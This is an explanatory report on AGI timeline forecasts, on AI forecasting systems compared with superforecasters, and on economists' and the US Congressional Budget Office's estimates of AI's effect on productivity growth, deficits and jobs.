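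Forecasting panels can disagree by nearly two decades about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put a 25% chance on AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety put about 28% on AGI by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, which explains some of the gap, and Samotsvety's own forecasts had moved much earlier since 2022. But Samotsvety's members also knew more about AI than the superforecasters did and were more likely to have joined because they thought it important. Eli Lifland, one of the group's leaders, later worked on *AI 2027*, so its forecast isn't fully independent of the AI safety community's.

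The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, pools public forecasts on subjects such as AI and semiconductors for US policy officials. It mostly covers events within a few years, so it is more useful for tracking near-term indicators, such as how well export controls are working, than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 30 cents and you think the event is 50% likely, you expect to make 20 cents by buying it. Your purchase pushes the price up, so the price should move towards informed traders' estimate of the probability. Traders who are wrong lose money to those who are right, who can then bet more next time.

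Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money. Most Manifold questions are settled by the person who wrote them. Kalshi settles its own contracts, and Polymarket sends disputes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token. Who settles a question matters because traders look for gaps between its wording and its obvious meaning. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls this the main way in which markets mislead people who just want a forecast. For example, a market that appears to give the probability of AGI may actually be a bet on whether a press release will contain certain words.

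Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria, and has shown an expected year of about 2036. This is several years later than the Metaculus date, but Manifold's expected year is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. In October 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from about five years before its median to about twelve years after it, so traders with the same beliefs as the Metaculus forecasters would produce a later date on Manifold.

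TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi, a real-money market, put a 40% chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. On Polymarket, another real-money market, the chance of AGI by 2027 was 9%. The Kalshi price is surprisingly high next to Metaculus, where forecasters gave AGI from any developer a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A contract about OpenAI alone should be less likely to pay out, since Google or Anthropic might achieve AGI first. Traders probably have a much easier definition of AGI in mind, one that doesn't require robotics.

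### Why long-dated prices mislead

Even with perfect wording, the price of a contract that pays in ten years isn't a probability. Suppose a trader believes an event has a 60% chance of happening within ten years, and the contract pays $1 at the end if it does. She could instead earn 4% a year in government bonds, which would turn $1 into 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48. Her expected 60 cents is therefore worth 0.60/1.48, or about 41 cents, today. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think she believes the chance is 41%. If the contract paid in one year and she still put the chance at 60%, she would offer 58 cents, so the distortion is small over short periods.

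Multiplying the price by 1.48 would recover her belief only if she alone set the price, but someone also has to buy "no". An exchange collects one dollar for each pair of contracts, so if "yes" costs 41 cents, "no" costs 59 cents. The buyer of "no" could have bought bonds instead, so they should pay 59 cents only if they are at least 87% sure that the event won't happen.

The trader who gives the event a 60% chance would pay at most 27 cents for "no", so she would bet against it only if "yes" cost more than 73 cents. If "yes" costs between 41 and 73 cents, she does better not to trade, and her opinion has no effect on the price. Prices for unlikely events can also be too high. Someone certain that the event won't happen should pay no more than 68 cents for "no", so they have no reason to push the price of "yes" below 32 cents.

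Paying interest on the money in open positions largely solves this. Kalshi has done so since 2024, at a variable rate, so its AGI price should be less distorted than the example suggests. Polymarket introduced a reward of 4% a year in 2025, but only for selected long-dated markets. Manifold traders cannot invest their play money in bonds, but if they commit it for ten years, they still give up the chance to make quicker bets.

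### AI systems against superforecasters

AI systems now forecast alongside people on all of these platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute tests these systems on ForecastBench, which combines dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

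In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to break a question into parts, search for news and produce forecasts, and another model to combine their reasoning into one answer. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no named system had done before.

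"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if they were equally accurate. It would also be fairly common if one were slightly better. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

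The superforecasters also answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones, so the institute has to adjust each score for how hard the questions were. In a simplified example where lower scores are better, suppose the superforecasters average 0.08 on questions where a reference forecaster averages 0.15, and an AI system averages 0.10 on later questions where the same reference averages 0.18. The AI system has the worse raw score but ranks higher, because it beat the reference by 0.08 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.07. The result depends on how well the reference measures difficulty, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in the fall of 2026.

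Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, mainly objects that the human baseline is a snapshot of superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments, teams consistently did better than individuals, so the baseline understates what superforecasters can do. The company sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in this argument, but the experiments support it. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update noticed a bias in the other direction, because the benchmark compares each AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any single member.

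Good Judgment also doubts that market questions require much judgement. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and a sports or climate database would give anyone a good start on those. Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that a system could match superforecasters on market questions by copying the prices set by human traders. In earlier tests, GPT-4.5 saw the market price for each question, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

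Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of US interest rate forecasts that gives some support to this. The AI system did as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters were certain that rates would be cut in September 2025, while the market put the probability in the low 90s, and rates were cut. One correct forecast at those odds is little evidence of superior skill, although Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

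In early 2026, panellists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted when AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because developers keep entering new systems and one will eventually beat the baseline by luck.

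### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, then compared the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots.

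| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that when the bots gave 50% to the actual outcome, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. At −0.26, the professionals would give it 50.1%. Good Judgment's reply cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but that lead had almost disappeared by the spring tournament. Metaculus published the spring results after the reply.

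The professionals' remaining edge over the bots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals still do better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. In the spring they had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots' margins were larger on the questions where the bots did better.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In the summer, the pooled forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots may make similar mistakes, which pooling can't cancel out. These results suggest that which forecasters are pooled matters as much as how many there are. The Good Judgment Project also selected its best forecasters before pooling their forecasts.

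These teams consist of the best bots that outside developers have built. Metaculus separately tracks ordinary models that all receive the same prompt. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that these models would pass its community by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. The near-tie in the summer doesn't mean the second projection came true early, because that projection is about models without the bots' extra research tools and programming.

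In September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions. Alexander reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup. Their forecast had a Brier score of 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. This is only one question, and luck matters a lot in a contest of fifty questions, but it is a rare example of a crowd forecast about AI that has already resolved.

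Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes the improvement mostly to the amount of research AI can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He has come to think that human judgement is often a substitute for analysis people don't have time to do. He also says the agents are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability.

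AI forecasters have also made money. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander asked him whether he could do it again, and he said no, because his system had already taken the easy profits and others were competing for the rest. As more bots trade, market prices increasingly reflect AI forecasts. Bots also read market prices, and human forecasters use bots for research, so when a market, a bot and a professional agree, they may be relying on the same information.

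This success is still mostly on short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest forecasting periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that the institute's researchers still thought them weaker than top superforecasters in November 2026.

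Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI that included cryptographic checks on data centres. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unlike the ones the systems had proved accurate on.

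## Economists' models of productivity and growth

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth usually model the economy as a list of tasks, such as drafting contracts, answering customers and laying bricks, whereas forecasters on Metaculus can use any method. The economists estimate which tasks AI can do, how often using it would save employers money, and how large a share of the economy those tasks make up. An AI system that cut the cost of processing invoices by a fifth would add more to national output than one that wrote superb sonnets, which would add almost nothing because hardly anyone pays for them.

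Most of these estimates adapt a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He released it in 2024 and later published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025).

### The task-based formula

Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. It is economists' usual measure of what technology adds. His formula is:

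TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose a country spends $100 on everything it produces, and $5 of that goes on tasks AI affects. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 10%, the country can make the same things for $99.50, so productivity rises by about 0.5%. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, shows that for small improvements in a competitive economy, the productivity gain depends only on how much is spent on an activity and how much cheaper it gets, however complicated the links between industries.

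Acemoglu splits each half of the formula in two. For the share of GDP, he starts with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in a US government database of occupations a language model could do. He estimates that the exposed tasks make up 19.9% of GDP. But a firm will automate a task only if that is cheaper than paying a person. Svanberg and colleagues had found that American firms would save money on only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could handle, and Acemoglu applied their figure to AI in general. He therefore estimates that AI could affect 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of the economy within ten years.

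Acemoglu based the cost saving on two experiments. Customer service staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time. He averaged these figures to get 27%. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%. The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over ten years. In a 2024 article for Fortune, he used a saving of 14% and got a gain of 0.66%, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

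Experiments mostly test easy, well-defined tasks. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on harder ones, which lowers his estimate of the TFP gain from 0.66% to about 0.55%. He was still giving the lower number in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expects GDP to rise more than TFP, by 1% to 1.5%, because higher productivity makes it worth buying more equipment. If equipment grows in step with output, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of 0.57, so a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by about 1.2%.

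Acemoglu hasn't raised his forecast, although he says models have improved faster than he expected. In a recent essay summarised by Inc. Russia, he uses a different method and again arrives at 5% of tasks. He thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of American work. Because electricity and computers spread slowly, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that within ten years. He calls the result "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

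The change in justification for "about a quarter" matters because cheaper AI would affect the two limits differently. If the limit is the price of the technology, as in the study of computer vision, cheaper AI will raise the figure. If the limit is how quickly firms can retrain staff and reorganise, cheaper AI may not help much. Acemoglu's own experience is an example of impressive technology saving little time. He has dictated with speech recognition software since 1997. Even a version advertised as 99% accurate forced him to reread every letter, because any wrong word might have changed the meaning.

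### How others reach larger numbers

With the same formula, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI would add 0.68 points a year to TFP growth, almost ten times as much as Acemoglu. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts the two papers side by side to show that the whole gap comes from the inputs. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows how much each contributes:

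| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.1% → 4.6% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 4.6% → 6.8% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | no change |

The 60% figure has the weakest support and makes the largest difference. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated jobs by the human abilities they require rather than task by task. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the figure is a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar.

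Aghion and Bunel have a better case for the 50%. Acemoglu's 23% is the share that was profitable to automate at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected how the share would rise as costs fell. Aghion and Bunel assumed a 22% annual fall in the cost of computing, which gives about 50% after ten years. A 50% annual fall would give about 80%. Replacing 23% with 50% would by itself raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.7% to 1.5%. The 40% saving is based partly on an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

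They also made an estimate without using tasks, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. American productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2007, and European growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% as electricity spread in the 1920s. If AI matters as much as these did, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Aghion and co-authors repeated this estimate in *Ignore the doomsayers*, published in Arab News. But the method assumes that AI will matter as much as technologies already known to have changed the economy, which is the point in dispute. The electricity comparison also assumes the extra growth starts in 2024, yet Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) still found only small effects on productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis they mostly finished in June 2026.

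Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, stayed closer to Acemoglu. Arnon works for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses American fiscal policy. He used the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues as Acemoglu did, but put the exposed share of the economy at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. Most of the gap comes from one of the five categories into which Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks, the one for tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. For convenience, they also gave each category a score, which was 0.5 for this one. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of such a task, which fell short of his cut-off, so he left the category out. Arnon went back to the original definition and counted these tasks as 70% exposed. He also gave more weight than Acemoglu did to tasks of which AI could do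 90% to 99%.

Arnon kept the 23%, assumed that labour savings would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and added an adoption curve based on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing. He expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades as firms run out of new uses. The economy ends up permanently larger but grows almost no faster than before. He leaves out new products, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation.

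Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, replaced the 23% with forecasts of how many firms will use AI. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, explain how they built the adoption scenarios. About 30% of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

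For each industry, they multiply the share of firms that adopt AI by the share of tasks it can help with, and by a 30% gain on each of those tasks. In an industry where AI can help with half the tasks and 60% of firms adopt it, productivity rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%, over the decade. In one where it can help with a tenth of the tasks, such as some kinds of construction, the same adoption gives 1.8%. They don't scale the gain down by labour's 57% share, because workers who finish sooner free up their computers and offices too. This makes the result 1.75 times what Acemoglu's method would give.

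The OECD team's 2025 estimate is that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, where finance and professional services are large, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Labour productivity, or output per worker, also rises when firms buy more equipment, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.25 to 0.6 range. The comparable American range from 2024 is 0.4 to 0.9. The top of the 2025 American range is close to the 1 to 1.5 points that the team estimates computers contributed during the American boom of the 1990s.

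Estimates by Filippucci, Gal and their co-authors have risen. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues reviewed their own and related work and estimated that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the United States. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief modelled 65 American industries and found that AI could add as much as 0.9 points a year.

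Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London gets a similar answer by projecting AI's contribution from recent trends in firms' spending on software, research and other non-physical assets. According to a 2026 talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, his central estimate is that AI will contribute up to 1 percentage point of annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. His method doesn't require guessing which tasks AI can do, but it assumes that firms have judged well how much to invest.

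### Estimates that describe the AI of 2023

Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD team all rely on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which describe the language models of 2023. The OECD's more optimistic scenarios add software built on those models, but not better models. The evidence on cost savings is no newer. The seven experiments behind the 30% gain, listed in the *Supplemental Appendix* to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2026 paper, all took place between 2020 and 2023. The customer service study, also used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, ran in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

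| Estimate | Added to annual TFP growth | AI abilities assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 points | 2023 language models |
| Arnon | about 0.15 points to 2035 | 2023 models, with savings that grow |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2023 models, with or without extra software |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points (range 0.07 to 1.24) | overlap with human abilities; savings from experiments up to 2023 |
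| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 points | savings from experiments up to 2023 |

The OECD team considers its 30% figure conservative because the average gain in the experiments is higher once all results are converted to output per hour. Earlier papers treated "40% less time" and "15% more output" as the same kind of number. But someone who needs 40% less time for each task can do 1/0.6 as many in an hour, which is 67% more. After the conversion, the average gain across the seven experiments is 57%, or 41% without those on programming.

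*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is an attempt to account for improvements in AI models. It reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and projects that the time a task takes will fall by 8% a year as models improve. Over ten years, this amounts to an average productivity gain of 175% on the affected tasks. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's 19.9% exposure and 57% labour share gives a gain of about 20% over the decade, roughly thirty times his estimate.

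Most of that increase comes from two errors in the calculation. It leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, and it uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving. A worker who gets 175% more done per hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the ten-year gain to about 7%, or somewhat more if customers respond to lower prices by buying more. If only 23% of the exposed tasks are worth automating, the gain falls to 1.7%, which is still more than twice Acemoglu's figure.

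Better models raise the estimate, but how much depends mostly on whether they also make AI worth using in more places. Acemoglu argues in his recent essay that they haven't yet, because there are still few ready-made applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce.

### The drag from industries AI barely touches

When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and spending moves to industries that haven't improved. The first industry becomes a smaller share of the economy, so its further gains add less and less to overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

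Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half work in office services, which AI improves, and half do hands-on work such as care and building, which it doesn't. People want equal amounts of each. When office workers become twice as productive, the economy needs fewer of them, and some move to hands-on work until the amounts match again.

| Output per office worker | Workers left in offices | Total output |
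|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 11 | 1.78 |
| unlimited | 0 | 2.00 |

The first doubling of office productivity raises total output by a third, and the third doubling raises it by only about a ninth. Even if office services were free, total output could at most double. The OECD team quotes Aghion and two co-authors, who wrote in an earlier paper that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

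Real buyers are more flexible than this. If office services became very cheap, people might buy far more of them and a little less of everything else. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the example. The drag exists when the elasticity is below 1 and reverses when it is above 1, because people then spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper.

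Filippucci and colleagues show that the economy would do worse if workers couldn't move from fast-improving industries to slow-improving ones. If nobody in the example could move, doubling office productivity would produce twice the office services but the same amount of care and building. Nobody would want the extra office services, so their price would collapse and total output wouldn't rise.

In their 2024 paper, the OECD economists found that the drag could noticeably reduce the gains if demand was rigid and workers and capital couldn't move. The gains were larger in a scenario where AI also improved manual work through robotics, because fewer industries lagged behind. In the 2026 version, they find that the drag stays small if either buyers or workers are flexible enough.

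One reason is that their gains are modest. If office productivity in the example rises by only 10%, total output rises by 4.8%, slightly less than the 5% that Acemoglu's formula gives. The drag becomes important in forecasts that AI will make part of the economy many times more productive.

### When AI also does the research

Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), notes on a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of half a per cent over a decade with the growth of 10% to 20% a year projected by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even with exposure, profitability and labour savings all set to 100%, the task-based formula gives a gain of only 57% over ten years, or between 4% and 5% a year. The formula measures a one-off fall in the cost of work that people already do, so projecting growth of 20% a year requires a different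 kind of model.

In 2024 Acemoglu said his estimate would prove too low if models could suddenly do much more than 4.6% of tasks, or if they revolutionised science and led to new materials and products. In his interview with Lichtenberg he said that very large gains would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubted it was near.

Growth theorists have modelled what might happen if machines could do every job. Today, investment alone can't produce rapid growth because machines need people to work with. In a standard model where labour's share of income is 57%, doubling a country's equipment without adding workers raises output by only about 35%. With full automation, doubling the machines would double output.

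If each dollar of machines then produced 40 cents of output a year, after allowing for wear, and society reinvested half of it, the stock of machines and output would both grow by 20% a year for as long as the raw materials lasted. If the machines also did research, their discoveries would raise the output from each dollar of machines. Once that reached 80 cents, growth would be 40% a year, and the larger economy could fund still more research.

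Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. Karger and colleagues summarise the review's finding that if AI automates both production and research, growth could become hyperbolic, with each doubling of output taking less time than the one before. If doublings took 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on, output would become infinite after 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the equations can at most describe the acceleration, which must end because of some limit they leave out. In Korinek's 2024 model, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

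Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, adds an account of how automation spreads. More computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Building chips and data centres quickly costs more, which slows this loop. The model can still produce growth far above historical rates before AI can do every task. Its main assumption is that, with enough computing power, AI will eventually be able to do any task, so no task will remain where a lack of human workers could limit growth.

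Recent work on what economists call weak links challenges that assumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models from the same year, by Jones and Tonetti and by Jones alone, in which AI automates production and research but some tasks still need people. Because the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the slowly improving human tasks hold back growth. Aghion and Bunel point out that research also has weak links, since AI can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory.

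A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes, allows for such bottlenecks and can still produce runaway growth if automation advances fast enough. The earlier example helps explain how both conclusions can hold. If AI makes half of all work free and people must still do the other half, output doubles and then stops growing. If AI then takes over half of what remains, output doubles again. In this simple economy, output grows exactly as fast as the remaining human share of the work shrinks. For growth of 30% a year, that share would have to fall from a half to less than 4% within ten years. Someone who expects explosive growth therefore has to believe that AI will keep taking over the hardest remaining tasks at that pace, including physical ones.

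In 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 50%, if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. They thought regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want might prevent it. The 50% is their judgement, since none of the models produces a probability. Most economists are more sceptical. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

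## Government projections and official scenarios

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth range from almost nothing to more than a percentage point, and governments have to plan before anyone knows which estimate is right. Budget offices need a single baseline projection to estimate what laws will cost, while planning bodies write scenarios to test whether a policy would still work if events surprised them.

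### The AI assumption in the American budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress nonpartisan estimates of what tax and spending laws will cost. Using several economic forecasts would give each tax cut several cost estimates, so CBO uses one. It assumes that current laws stay in force and, as CBO (2026) explained in January, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

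The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first included a productivity boost from AI in its February 2026 outlook, according to the CSIS commentary *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. CBO added 0.1 percentage points a year to its projection of total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner still used that figure in July in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), and they note that CBO has published no number for later years. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out* that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would be without AI.

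These two figures are consistent. The nonfarm business sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct gain to the whole economy is about 0.075 points a year, or 0.75% over ten years. Extra investment in equipment would supply roughly the rest. CBO's 0.075 is almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.07 and about half of Arnon's estimate to 2035, which puts it near the bottom of the economists' range.

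According to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, CBO bases the boost on generative AI applications "currently in production". It expects them to make businesses more efficient only gradually, because firms take years to build them into their work. CBO is therefore forecasting the spread of existing products, with little allowance for better ones.

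CBO lists AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast. AI might speed up the creation of new products and tasks, or it might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades, replacing gains that used to come from other technologies without adding to the trend. As evidence for the second possibility, Dynan and colleagues note that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through the arrival of several major technologies.

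Douglas Elmendorf, one of the three economists and a former CBO director, told The Center Square, a news service, that he would assume a bigger boost, though he doesn't think anybody can know the right number.

A projection aimed at the middle can also leave out small chances of large effects. If CBO's economists saw a 90% chance that AI will add 0.1 points a year and a 10% chance that it will add a full point, the average would be 0.19 points. The middle would still be 0.1, so they would publish the same figure as if they had dismissed rapid AI progress altogether.

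Growth statistics also won't soon show whether the AI adjustment was right. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range more than thirty times as wide as the adjustment.

### What the assumption is worth

Using CBO's sensitivity estimates, CSIS calculates that a lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. The effect of the AI assumption therefore equals a little over 1% of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027 to 2036. CBO also supplements its baseline with scenarios. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) tests four less favourable economic paths, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits.

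In a CSIS commentary, Philip Luck argues that CBO has been too quick to count on productivity gains from AI. American labour productivity grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. Luck attributes most of the increase to firms that kept too many workers during the pandemic and have since let their numbers fall. The industries that had held on to the most workers cut hours the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use workers and machines, rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

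Luck warns that the forecasting error could reach $2.2 trillion over a decade. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points, that is an error of about 0.7 points a year, or roughly two-thirds of the recent 1.1-point pickup. The $2.2 trillion figure assumes that the part of the pickup he traces to slower growth in labour reverses completely. If only the AI assumption were wrong, the cost would be closer to $300 billion. Luck's evidence is also about the past, while CBO argues that most of the gains are still to come.

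The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects economic growth of 3.0% a year over its eleven-year budget window, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) contrasts with CBO's 1.8%. After ten years, that difference would make the economy about 12% larger, twelve times the gain CBO expects from AI. It is unclear from the growth rate alone how much of the difference the administration attributes to AI.

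Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's thirty-year projections and add four scenarios in which AI has larger effects. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which they consider "exceedingly difficult" to estimate. In the mildest scenario, AI raises annual TFP growth in the business sector by another 0.5 points, and everyone's income rises in proportion. The next two keep the same growth but give the extra income to the richest fifth, and in one of them 2% fewer people work. In the most severe, TFP grows one point faster, 6% fewer people work, and owners of capital receive all the gains.

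Federal debt, which CBO expects to reach 175% of GDP in 2056, would be 39 percentage points lower in the mildest scenario. The Center Square reports that it would be 49 points lower in the most severe one. This improvement in public finances despite mass job losses depends on the rule that current law stays in force. About 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices rather than with other people's incomes. Congress would have to let retirees fall further behind workers for thirty years. Elmendorf expects Congress to respond to the disruption instead, which would offset some or all of the improvement.

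### Jobs and electricity

CBO does not project mass unemployment. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, CBO director Swagel (2026) expects employers to add an average of 44,000 jobs a month from 2028 to 2036, fewer than in recent years. He attributes the slowdown to an ageing population and weaker demand for labour. He projects that unemployment will peak at 4.6% in 2026 and fall to 4.2% by 2032. In the most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI gradually raises unemployment by 2 percentage points and takes another 4% of adults out of the labour force.

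The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the official ten-year projections for individual occupations. A projection of total employment can't show whether AI is moving people between occupations. If 500,000 customer service jobs disappeared and hospitals hired 500,000 more carers, the total wouldn't change.

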